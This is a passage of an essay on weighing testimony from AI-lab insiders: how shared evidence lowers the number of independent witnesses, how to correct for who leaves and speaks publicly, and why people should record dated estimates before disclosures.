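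The reasoning behind a probability is the most useful thing to ask for besides the probability itself. In the model Srinivasan and colleagues use, ten people who all share the same half of their evidence count as 1.8 independent witnesses if they report only probabilities. If they also explain their reasons, a listener can count the shared half once and add each person's own half, so the ten count as 5.5. Because explanations take effort, Srinivasan and colleagues propose paying people according to how much their reports improve a supervisor's forecast, and having the supervisor ignore any report without reasons.

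That last rule would exclude insiders whose contracts forbid them to explain. But an insider can often say without revealing secrets whether they saw something themselves, how many separate episodes they have in mind, and whether their colleagues heard about those episodes from the same person. Such answers would have shown that much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati.

Insiders deserve more weight on a lab's conduct than on how hard it is to control advanced AI. Ten alignment specialists who have read the same papers might share 90% of their evidence about the technical problem, so they would count as only 1.1 independent witnesses, wherever they work. Ten employees from different teams might share only 20% of their evidence about how managers behave, so they would count as 3.6. These percentages are guesses. Insiders' advantage on the technical question may have grown by late 2026, when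 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic described internal tests of models that outsiders could not use.

Anyone counting critics also has to allow for who leaves and who can speak. In the earlier invented example, 30% of a lab's 1,000 employees distrusted its leaders, compared with 30 of the 37 people (81%) who left and spoke publicly. One can correct for this by dividing the number of speakers in each group by the chance that a member of that group would leave and speak. That chance was 10% for distrustful employees and 1% for contented ones, which gives 30/0.10 = 300 distrustful employees and 7/0.01 = 700 contented ones, and so the true share of 30%. Real rates are much harder to know, and wrongly assuming that 2% of contented employees would leave and speak would raise the estimate to 46%. So it is better to try several plausible rates than to trust one corrected figure.

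People should write down their estimates before a disclosure, with the date and their main evidence. Afterwards, an insider who lost trust a year earlier and an outsider who lost it on reading the news may give the same figure, and nobody can tell from the figure which of them had evidence other than the disclosure. An insider who cannot publish an estimate could leave it in a sealed, dated note with a lawyer or another trusted person, to be opened once the facts are public, provided the note contains nothing their contract forbids them to share.
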